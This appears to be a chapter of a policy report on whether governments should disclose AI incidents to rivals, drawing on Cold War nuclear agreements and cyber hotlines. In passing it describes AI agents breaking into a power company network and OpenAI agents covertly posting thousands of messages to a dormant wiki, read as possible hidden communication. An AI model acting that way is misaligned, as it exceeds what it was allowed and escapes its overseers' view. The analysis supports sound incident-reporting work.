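Greater capability does not by itself favour openness, because C grows too. The better a model is, the more a rival would gain from learning how it works, what it can do or which flaws it has found. If L and C both triple in the power-company case, the comparison changes from $100 million against $40 million to $300 million against $120 million, and the notice is still worth sending. Tripling both would not change the decision in the table's third row either, where the government stays silent. If C instead rises tenfold while L triples, the power-company comparison becomes $300 million against $400 million, and the notice is no longer worth sending.

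The outcome depends on whether the facts in a notice become more valuable as models improve. Training methods and test results do, but the time an agent started, the addresses it used and whether the company has stopped it probably don't. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, for example, described what the model had been able to read and how it got in, but not how OpenAI had built it. Even a bare admission of responsibility discloses something. Competitors learned from OpenAI's account of what happened in July that it had an unreleased model capable of such an attack, although the break-in had already shown this to anyone who investigated it.

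One reason to disclose incidents that a victim has noticed or soon will is that silence protects the secret only briefly and makes whoever kept quiet look guilty afterwards. OpenAI did not publicly disclose that its agents had been writing to a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published a report in September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, emphasised the weeks of silence. A rival intelligence service could also have found the posts and might have mistaken them for a covert communications system.

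Disclosure also makes sense when criminals are already using a software flaw, because the flaw is then much less useful as a secret weapon and may harm the country that keeps it secret. The case is also strong when an agent is still running on foreign machines, because its abilities give its home country no advantage while nobody controls it, and each hour of delay may increase the damage. Accidents caused by a badly configured test are even easier to disclose, since a notice reveals carelessness rather than a valuable method.

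The military drone is a harder case because admitting that it has malfunctioned may reveal where it is and how it fails, which an opposing commander could exploit. But a Chinese ship nearby may be minutes from firing, so the chance of a misreading and the possible loss are both very large. A brief message saying that nobody intended the drone's behaviour would usually be worth that risk, and an explanation of the fault could wait.

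Keeping an incident secret is easier to defend when a laboratory stops an AI agent before it reaches anyone else. The rival has seen nothing it could misread, and describing the incident might reveal a great deal about the model. The decision is harder when a model's weights are stolen. Another country may deserve to know that criminals have a dangerous model, but telling a rival about the theft also gives its intelligence service a reason to look for the stolen copy. The case for a warning becomes much stronger once the thieves have started using the model to attack people.

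Companies and governments will often get different answers from the same formula. A company that gives a warning bears the embarrassment, the angry customers and any loss of trade secrets, while a misreading between governments would mostly hurt other people. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore keep quiet too often. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said OpenAI would support laws requiring companies to report breaches. Such a law would let officials weigh the risk of a misreading, rather than leaving companies to decide on disclosure based on their own interests.

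## What did nuclear rivals tell each other while keeping their weapons secret?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union hid their warhead designs and submarine positions from each other. But they exchanged notices of missile tests and naval exercises, and by 1988 each had inspectors living beside one of the other's missile plants. They had begun in 1963 with a measure that required neither side to reveal anything.

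### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev negotiated through diplomatic channels that sometimes delayed messages by many hours. Kennedy's advisers received two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviets intended. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how quickly the crisis changed minds about a direct line. A proposal for one had failed in 1958, but two months after the crisis the United States tried again, with a paper warning that either side might mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one. A teletype link between Washington and Moscow opened on 30 August 1963.

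The hotline carried only what a leader chose to write. In June 1967, as Israel was defeating the Soviet Union's Arab allies, President Johnson and Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin exchanged 20 messages. Johnson tried to assure Kosygin that the United States also wanted the fighting to stop. Kosygin replied that Johnson's information about an Israeli halt in Syria was wrong, and threatened military action unless the war ended within hours. Johnson sent the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment, although the danger soon passed, partly because Israel had taken the ground it wanted.

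Johnson was giving assurances about an army he did not command. A president who passed on a company's assurance that its AI agent had stopped would be in the same position. If the agent had not stopped, Beijing would have to decide whether the president was misinformed or lying.

Leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure in emergencies, not just to calm things down. Henry Kissinger wrote that during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 he helped draft a hotline message to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow, and Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send his toughest message as president, about the invasion of Afghanistan. Miller adds that a leaders' line bypasses most of the government, including people who might know what a message means. Still, both countries have kept the hotline working since 1963, adding satellites, then fax and finally email.

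### Accidents, ships and missile tests

Later agreements specified what the two sides had to tell each other.

| Agreement | What each side told the other | What it could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | An unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation; unidentified objects on warning systems, if they could lead to war; missile tests aimed beyond its borders towards the other side | The weapon's design, the cause of the accident, how the warning system worked |
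| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | A ship's next manoeuvre, by signal; exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft, three to five days ahead | The ship's mission, the position of submerged submarines |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | The planned date, launch area and impact area of every long-range ballistic missile test, at least 24 hours ahead | The purpose of the test, the missile's performance, a submarine's exact position |

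The weakness of the 1971 agreement was that each government judged whether its own accidents were serious enough to report. On 9 November 1979 a training tape caused American warning computers to display a massive Soviet attack. Officers found the mistake within minutes. Soviet leaders learned of it from the press, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain about the danger. The Soviet Union was no more open about a false alarm from its own satellites in September 1983, which became widely known only in the 1990s. A rival would want to know about such errors, but neither government clearly breached the agreement by staying silent, because once officers had found the fault, the government could argue that no risk of war remained.

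American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely in the 1960s that they sometimes collided. In May 1967, an American destroyer, the USS Walker, scraped against Soviet ships on two successive days. A 1972 agreement between the two countries barred crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and gave captains signals for announcing what they were about to do. Soviet negotiators also wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, so both navies could go on watching each other at close range.

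Dangerous encounters became less frequent, and the Harvard researcher Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" in a 1985 article. Better relations in the early 1970s probably explain some of the improvement, but the navies kept meeting regularly to review incidents after relations soured again. The rules were also easy to check, because a captain could see whether the other ship was obeying them. But the rules could not settle political disputes. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right to pass through Soviet waters in the Black Sea.

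By then the two governments were about to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they had agreed in September 1987 to establish. The American centre was in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry. Duty officers worked day and night, exchanging messages in formats both sides had settled beforehand. The centres handled routine notices and left crisis talks to the leaders and diplomats.

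A 1988 agreement extended those notices to missile tests. A notice gave away little, because the other side's satellites and radars would detect the launch anyway. But it helped the rival prepare its sensors to study the missile, which may be one reason the agreement allowed the launch at any time within four days. For a missile fired from a submarine, the notice named only a broad area of ocean.

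A notice also has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995 a research rocket was launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had given Russia accurate notice weeks earlier, but somebody in Moscow failed to pass it on to the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides brought him the case used for authorising a nuclear strike.

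### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the correct code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, first to weapons in Europe, where an allied soldier might seize one or a local commander might fire it without orders. American officials wanted Soviet weapons locked too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans.

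In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American precautions in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt similar ones. American scientists reportedly also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings. The Americans passed on the idea of a coded lock and the reasons for having one. There is no good public evidence that they handed over a working lock or its circuit designs in the 1960s, and Soviet engineers built their own devices. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) calls this episode "cooperation with the Soviet Union", which may suggest a larger exchange than the evidence supports.

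*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, helps explain why states can share some safety technologies more easily than others. They can share a simple technology by describing it, because competent engineers can work out the rest. Complex systems depend on practical knowledge that is hard to write down, so experts from the two countries have to work together long enough to pass it on. That requires trust and gives each side more chances to learn what the other wants to hide.

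The locks became harder to share as they improved. Designers put later versions deep inside the warhead so that a thief couldn't easily bypass them. An American helping to install one would have needed to know a good deal about the foreign warhead, and might have revealed something about American ones. The New York Times reported in 2007 that after the September 2001 attacks the United States had considered giving such locks to Pakistan but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Pakistan accepted help with less sensitive equipment, such as fences and detectors.

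RAND thinks discussing risk management protocols or incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation, because safety work on AI can also improve performance. The history of the locks suggests a slightly less cautious rule. A government can tell a rival that a safeguard exists and why it is useful, even when it can't safely help install it. But if the rival could copy the safeguard from a description, the government must assume the rival will copy everything described, including anything that improves performance.

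### A factory gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required far more openness. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991, according to Brookings (2016). The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but trucks carried these missiles and could move them at night, so each side wanted inspectors on the ground.

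The Americans proposed letting inspectors visit any site at any time. Coe and Vaynman date this proposal to the first round of talks, between 1980 and 1983. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), which draws on declassified documents from both governments, dates it to March 1987 and adds that Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting. The later date fits better with the alarm in Washington that year. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), Reagan administration officials who opposed a treaty had argued for such inspections because they were unrealistic.

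Once the Soviet Union seemed willing to allow inspections, American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories, near stealth aircraft and advanced radar. Coe and Vaynman report in their online appendix that the CIA advised dropping on-site inspections entirely. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, recalls in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016) that a White House official called the risk of opening American sites the "Fruit Loops problem". Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union could have demanded entry to a Kellogg's cereal factory to check for missile production. Glitman also says that each time his team proposed an inspection rule, they found a way around it and proposed a stricter one. They made progress only when they accepted that some cheating might go undetected.

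Soviet negotiators offered to let inspectors inside missile plants when the Americans were asking only to post them at the gates. Glitman thought such offers were partly propaganda. But Soviet leaders had also become less worried about inspections, having decided that their generals objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. Governments considering what to disclose about AI should ask whether a company or ministry is calling something a security secret mainly because it is embarrassing.

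The hardest problem was a plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains. It had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that the Americans feared an SS-20 might leave the plant inside an SS-25's slightly larger canister. Opening every canister would have ruled this out, but it would also have revealed much more about the Soviet Union's newest missile than Moscow was willing to show.

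The first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 looked alike, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how the negotiators arranged to check this difference. Up to 30 American inspectors could live at Votkinsk for as long as 13 years, watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. They weighed and measured any railway car large enough to hold a banned missile, and could then use an imaging device to measure the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and look inside with the cap off. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Utah, where they could monitor the gates and stop, measure and weigh large vehicles.

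Accounts differ on who thought of the imaging device. According to the Federation's history, Soviet negotiators proposed the sensors, while Coe and Vaynman credit American experts, who had begun in 1983 to study ways to monitor factory gates. Glitman remembers half-jokingly suggesting an X-ray machine, and a scientist telling him that anything powerful enough would "cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals". The negotiators wrote the machine into the treaty before it existed. American engineers then built it and had to explain it to the Soviets in detail, because Moscow needed to know that it would show the Americans no more than the two sides had agreed.

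A second sensor let inspectors at missile bases learn how many warheads a missile carried without learning how the warheads worked. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the two gave off different patterns of neutrons. In 1989 an American team measured both missiles under Soviet supervision to get reference readings. At later inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, both sides recorded the readings taken outside each canister. If a reading differed from the reference by more than 50 per cent, the hosts had to open that canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened.

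Even this narrow measurement caused a serious dispute. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to the X-ray machine, questioning its safety and how the Americans stored its recordings. On 1 March they refused to let it scan a railway car, which the Americans then watched for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets moved that car and two others out without scans, and the US secretary of state protested. According to the Federation of American Scientists, experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk revising the procedures, and the machine was working by the end of the month. In the meantime, the American inspectors had still been able to examine the cars by hand and look inside the first canister.

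Coe and Vaynman treat the treaty as a rare case where inspections reassured each side without endangering the other, although everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a new missile that the treaty banned. By 2018, American officials had told Moscow the Russian name for the missile's launcher, the companies that made the missile and the coordinates of its tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Each detail also gave Russia clues about how the United States had been watching. Russia denied the violation, and the treaty ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew.

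### Scientists at each other's nuclear tests

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 brought each side's scientists even closer to the other's weapons. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. American officials doubted that distant earthquake sensors could measure Soviet explosions accurately. The Soviet Union had long resisted compulsory test inspections, which it regarded as espionage.

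In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the size of the explosion. But a cable so close to a warhead could also pick up electrical signals that might reveal something about the warhead's design, so the monitoring rules that followed allowed the host to install equipment to block those signals. As at Votkinsk, the two sides agreed on the one fact they needed, then on ways to prevent the collection of other information.

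The experiment helped both countries ratify the treaty in 1990. The new measurements had little practical use, because the Soviet Union conducted its last test that year and the United States stopped in 1992. But weapons scientists who had met through the experiment helped organise joint work on guarding nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. This supports RAND's view that experts who already know each other can make later cooperation possible. It also fits Ding's account, since by then the scientists had some experience of protecting their secrets while working together.

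### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

The agreements described so far covered weapons, but the broadest duty to warn came from an accident at a power station. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told neither its neighbours nor most of its own people. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and at first got none. That evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences.

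By staying silent, the Soviet government had delayed discovery by about two days. It couldn't have delayed it much longer, because the wind was carrying fallout abroad, where any country with detectors could analyse it. Meanwhile, people downwind lost time when they could have been keeping children indoors or cows off contaminated grass.

Secrecy had also made the accident more likely. A reactor of the same type near Leningrad had suffered a partial accident in 1975 that pointed to dangerous features of the design, but the operators at Chernobyl never received a proper warning about them. In August 1986 Soviet scientists gave a long and unusually frank account of the disaster at a meeting in Vienna, but they still placed most of the blame on the operators. Foreign governments learned a great deal about the fallout that year, but too little about the reactor's design flaws. In 1992 advisers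 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear organisation, revised the Soviet explanation and put much more weight on the design of the reactor and its control rods.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. If an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and threaten another country's safety, the government must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then supply details that help them protect people, such as the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather and radiation measurements. It can provide some of this in confidence, and the convention does not entitle its neighbours to inspect the reactor.

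The convention covers accidents involving "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including the reactors in warships and submarines, but it does not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Article 3 lets countries choose to report other nuclear accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would do so for accidents involving their weapons. This compromise brought the nuclear powers into the convention, but it kept reporting voluntary for the accidents they were most likely to hide.

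Their record since then is mixed. In October 1986, a week after the convention opened for signature, an explosion crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, near Bermuda. Moscow informed Washington within about a day and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The Soviet leadership had evidently learned from Chernobyl, and American forces nearby would soon have noticed the submarine anyway.

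Russia was much less forthcoming in August 2019, when an explosion during a test of a secret weapon near the village of Nyonoksa killed at least five nuclear specialists. Officials changed their account, and several Russian stations that send radiation data to an international network stopped transmitting. The convention probably did not require a notice, because the accident released little radiation beyond Russia's borders. But the nuclear powers had promised to be open voluntarily about accidents of this sort.

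### How much of this applies to AI?

Many of these measures followed crises or accidents. The hotline came after the Cuban missile crisis, the naval rules after years of collisions, and the convention after Chernobyl. Governments had known about the dangers earlier, as the failed hotline proposal of 1958 shows, but had not thought them urgent enough. These examples don't show that a crisis always produces an agreement, because histories rarely cover the agreements that rivals failed to make after a crisis. Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan when an accident could be much worse than earlier ones.

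Worsening political relations can end the more demanding measures. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. When Russia suspended its participation, both governments said they would keep sending missile launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Those notices require little effort, and neither government wanted the other to mistake a test for an attack. They don't replace the treaty, because a country can announce every test and still build as many missiles as it likes.

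Nuclear negotiators also had the advantage of limiting things they could count. The first agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, restricted missile launchers because American satellites could see silos and submarines but could not reliably count missiles. Satellites cannot count copies of a model's weights. The sensor at Votkinsk worked because a banned missile had a second stage 20 centimetres shorter than a permitted one, but a banned AI model would have no outward difference from a permitted one.

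Missiles also changed slowly. The INF negotiators chose 13 years of inspections because they expected the banned missiles to be nearly obsolete by then. An AI developer may replace its best model within months and alter the one in use without telling anyone, so an inspector's findings could be out of date before the inspector finished writing them up. Incident notices are less affected because each describes an event at a particular time.

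Finally, the superpowers' governments owned the weapons they were discussing, but they didn't always know what they had. Near the end of the INF talks, Glitman's team discovered American rockets, used for launching satellites and similar work, that could look like banned missiles. The people running those programmes didn't know that the negotiations affected them, and the Soviet side had the same problem. Still, the officers who sent launch notices could at least get the date and place from their own armed forces, whereas an official warning Beijing about an AI agent would have to get the details from a private company.

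## What do cyber agreements show about rivals that must hide their tools?

Rival governments have been making agreements about hacking since 2013, even though they, like AI rivals, lack much of what helped missile negotiators. They cannot count each other's hacking tools by satellite, private companies own most of the networks at risk, and a victim may need months to work out who broke in.

A hacking tool is also much easier to ruin than a missile. Many of the best tools depend on a flaw that the software's vendor doesn't know about. If the target's engineers catch the tool, they can work out which flaw it uses, and the vendor can fix that flaw for every customer. Stuxnet, a program that most specialists attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by exploiting several unknown flaws in Windows. Researchers discovered the program in 2010, and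 Microsoft had fixed those flaws by the end of the year.

Inspections could do similar damage. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study from the Berlin think tank interface, explains that inspectors checking a state's stock of unknown flaws would need access to its systems and might expose weaknesses in them. They would also struggle to know what to look for, because defenders test their networks with the same scanners that attackers use. Chinese hackers increasingly break in through ordinary remote-access services and then use administrative software already on the system, so a search for malicious files might find nothing.

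### Breaking in to defend

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan applies the security dilemma to hacking. A serious attack on a well-defended network can take months to prepare, so a government that wants the option in a crisis has to break in beforehand. Governments also break into foreign networks defensively, to learn what a rival's hackers are planning. The victim sees much the same thing in both cases, an intruder who could stay and watch or start doing damage. It may well assume the worst and break into the other side's networks in response.

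An intrusion into a rival's network can be defensive. According to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, Dutch intelligence got into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014, watched the group attack American government systems, and warned Washington. A Russian engineer who discovered the intrusion would have had little reason to think the Dutch were only protecting an ally. The Americans also couldn't show Moscow this evidence without revealing how they had obtained it.

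In Jervis's terms, defence and attack are hard to tell apart here. Buchanan's account also assumes that somebody chose to break in, but if the intruder is an AI agent inside a power company's network, the victim must consider the possibility that the agent broke in without anyone deciding that it should.

### Who answers, and what the messages contain

Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the first major agreement on 17 June 2013, shortly after Edward Snowden began leaking documents about American surveillance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) describes three lines of communication, one of which reused the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers because they were already staffed around the clock. The table compares these lines with later arrangements.

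| Arrangement | Who answers | What a message contains |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russia technical exchange, 2013 | Each country's computer emergency response team | Signs of malware that seems to come from the other's territory |
| US–Russia Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, cyber use from 2013 | Duty staff at the State Department and the Russian defence ministry | A formal inquiry about an incident of national concern |
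| US–Russia voice line, 2013 | The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Whatever the two officials need to discuss in a crisis |
| OSCE contact points, 2013 | A policy or technical official in each country | Questions and concerns about an incident |
| US–China requests, 2015 | Police, security and justice officials | Requests to investigate, preserve evidence or stop malicious activity, and updates on the results |
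| UN directory, 2024 | Diplomatic and technical contacts in each country | Questions and information about an incident, including one affecting critical infrastructure |

The duty officer who receives an inquiry seldom knows the answer and has to pass the question to an agency that might. A useful inquiry gives that agency something to search for, such as the times of an intrusion and the internet addresses involved, but it doesn't have to describe the sender's own tools.

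The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* divides the OSCE's cyber measures into 11 for transparency, adopted in 2013, and 5 for cooperation, adopted in 2016. All 16 are voluntary, and the Russian Foreign Ministry (2016) listed their voluntary nature among the main elements of its approach.

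The transparency measures include sharing views on threats, explaining national policies and holding consultations to avoid misunderstandings. States also exchange lists of the terms they use, because they have no agreed vocabulary. Under measure 8 of the OSCE (2016) text, each state names a contact point, updates its details every year and reports any change within 30 days. The cooperation measures cover workshops, protected channels, critical infrastructure, software flaws and work with companies.

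The OSCE reported in 2023 that 56 of the 57 states had named a contact point. Its staff test the network with exercises ranging from simple questions to scenarios in which several countries must work together. The organisation also reports that 98 per cent of its members have implemented at least one of the 16 measures.

In 2022, the United Nations agreed to build a worldwide directory of cyber contacts. It opened in May 2024 with contacts from 92 countries (Digital Watch, *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security*, 2024) and had contacts from more than 120 by October 2025 (Digital Watch, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025). Such lists go out of date, so some organisations that keep them send a "ping", a test message that measures how long a contact takes to reply. *Operationalizing Directory Points of Contact Cyber Confidence Building*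 (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this practice and recommends regularly asking states for updates. A quick reply shows that the contact can be reached, but that person may still be unable to get an honest answer from an intelligence service.

The working group that created the directory finished in 2025, and the General Assembly replaced it with a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism. The forum's organisational meeting ended without agreement on an agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. At the first full session, held in New York on 20–24 July 2026, Russia called for legally binding agreements and improvements to the directory, according to NAMIB's *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026). Vanuatu's delegate worried about the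 number of overlapping channels, a United Nations transcript shows. A small country with few specialists may not know which contact to use, and even a large one could lose time if its rival sends a warning to the wrong office.

### The warning to Moscow in October 2016

The United States first used the cyber line through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers during the 2016 presidential election. The Democratic National Committee had announced in June that Russian hackers had broken into its network, but American officials did not publicly blame the Russian government until 7 October. Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that differences between the intelligence agencies often delayed such statements, especially when they had to say how confident they were. The homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, said that on 1 October the administration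 still had not decided whether to name Russia or who would do it.

American officials had already begun warning Russia privately. The CIA director raised the interference with the head of Russia's Federal Security Service on 4 August, and Obama confronted Putin in China on 5 September. On 7 October Susan Rice, the national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written message from Obama threatening severe economic consequences. Putin replied about a week later with what Rice called "denial and obfuscation", and mentioned that Russia remained a nuclear power.

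The message over the cyber line followed on 31 October, eight days before the election. NBC News quoted one sentence: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The message also mentioned the scanning of state election systems. The committee counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, but only three had any substance. In one, the United States supplied more technical information. Russia denied any connection and said it had suffered some of the same activity.

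Russian officials give a partly similar account. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017), Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council called the first message "vaguely-worded". He said that a second request, with specific internet addresses, arrived in early 2017, and that Washington never followed up on Russia's "exhaustive answers". A Russian cybersecurity official later offered to publish the correspondence if Washington agreed, according to the newspaper's *Russia Is Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election 'Interference'*. Without the full correspondence, outsiders can't judge how useful Russia's answers were.

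An American intelligence official called the first message "muddled" because it set no clear limit and named no consequence. The specialist article *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) says the line was meant for sharing technical facts about intrusions that might look like deliberate attacks, but Obama's officials thought they already knew who was responsible and wanted Russia to stop. The article suggests they chose the line because they preferred a written message and the leaders' hotline seemed too dramatic. Rice told the committee that officials also chose it because Russia kept objecting that Washington wasn't using the official channels.

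The effect of the warnings is hard to judge. Rice believed Russia could have done more and chose not to, perhaps because of American deterrence, but she admitted that nobody could be certain. Russia may never have planned to attack the voting systems. Meanwhile, WikiLeaks kept publishing emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman until the election. Russia's denial was no more useful as evidence than the one in the power-company case.

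In December, the United States retaliated and published technical details of Russian hacking. Outside experts found the details inconsistent and of little use. Governments often keep their best evidence secret because releasing it would show how they collected it, so the evidence they release may be too weak to convince anyone.

### The Obama–Xi promise on commercial theft

In September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping instead promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking in order to help its companies compete. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) adds that the two countries would answer each other's requests for help with investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and well each side had responded, and a hotline would deal with requests that ran into trouble.

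The promise restricted one use of hacking but not the tools themselves, so neither side had to reveal any. Both sides could still steal military and political secrets. Restricting only one use made agreement easier but compliance harder to judge. If hackers copy a jet engine design, the victim can discover the theft without learning whether the design went to an air force or an airliner manufacturer.

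The American security company FireEye produced the best-known measurement of what happened next. It tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. According to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, FireEye counted more than 70 successful intrusions in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a fall of 90 per cent in two years and concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

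But a little under half of the fall had happened by July 2015, two months before the promise. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) therefore looks for earlier causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The promise itself | Intrusions fell to almost nothing within eight months | The decline began in mid-2014 |
| American indictments and threats of sanctions | The United States charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, just before the decline, and was openly considering sanctions in September 2015 | Other changes happened at the same time |
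| Xi's reforms | He was centralising military hacking and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain | FireEye saw no coordinated change among the groups still active |
| Public exposure | FireEye's own 2013 report had traced thefts to a Chinese military unit | More than a year passed before the decline |
| Better concealment | FireEye could count only what it detected, mostly among its customers | It is hard to test, because successful hiding leaves little evidence |

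MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* describes the argument that the decline resulted from the indictments, which John Carlin, the former head of the Justice Department's national security division, had overseen. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits several others. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned against treating FireEye's figures as proof that the agreement was working. The causes may also have worked together. Xi might have found it easy to promise less commercial theft if he already wanted tighter control over his hackers, and the threat of sanctions gave him a reason to promise it that month.

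The thefts never stopped entirely. FireEye found 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, while other groups turned to targets in Russia and Asia. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing rejected the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Washington had less to offer China in return for restraint.

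American agencies have since accused Chinese hackers of entering power, water and transport networks to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. The 2015 promise didn't cover such preparations, which we would expect if Buchanan's argument is right.

### What a contact point can do

Contact points cost little because governments can use staff and equipment they already have. They also survive bad relations. In September 2020, Putin proposed restoring high-level talks with the United States on cybersecurity and keeping the channels through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers working (Putin, 2020, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Vladimir Putin, President of the Russian Federation*). The OSCE's contact network was still operating more than a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

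The same events show how little these contacts restrain a government. When Putin made his proposal, hackers were inside American agencies' networks, using code they had hidden in an update from the software company SolarWinds. Washington later identified them as Russian foreign intelligence. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled satellite modems there and cut the remote connection to thousands of wind turbines in Germany. The European Union and the United States blamed Russia. Russia, Ukraine and Germany all belonged to the OSCE network.

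The public record probably makes cyber lines look worse than they are. Warnings about deliberate operations become known because politicians argue about them and committees investigate. If a message cleared up an accident, both governments would have good reason to keep it secret. Still, nobody has published a convincing example of a cyber line preventing a conflict, so claims that they work rest mostly on theory.

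That logic is stronger for a stray AI agent than for election interference. Russia had good reason to deny its interference in 2016, whereas a government whose company had lost control of an agent would want the victim to find it. Similarly, interface argues that confidence-building measures can't prevent an intended conflict but may stop an unintended one from escalating. Even then, a contact point can pass on only the evidence that the company and its government are willing to share.

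### Fixing a flaw or keeping it

A government that finds an unknown software flaw can tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying and attack. Telling the maker protects the government's own citizens, but it also protects its rivals, and the government can no longer use the flaw once it is fixed. Under rules published in 2017, American agencies weigh how widely people use the software, how much harm the flaw could do, how valuable it is to intelligence, and how likely others are to find it. The rules favour disclosure in most cases but allow exceptions.

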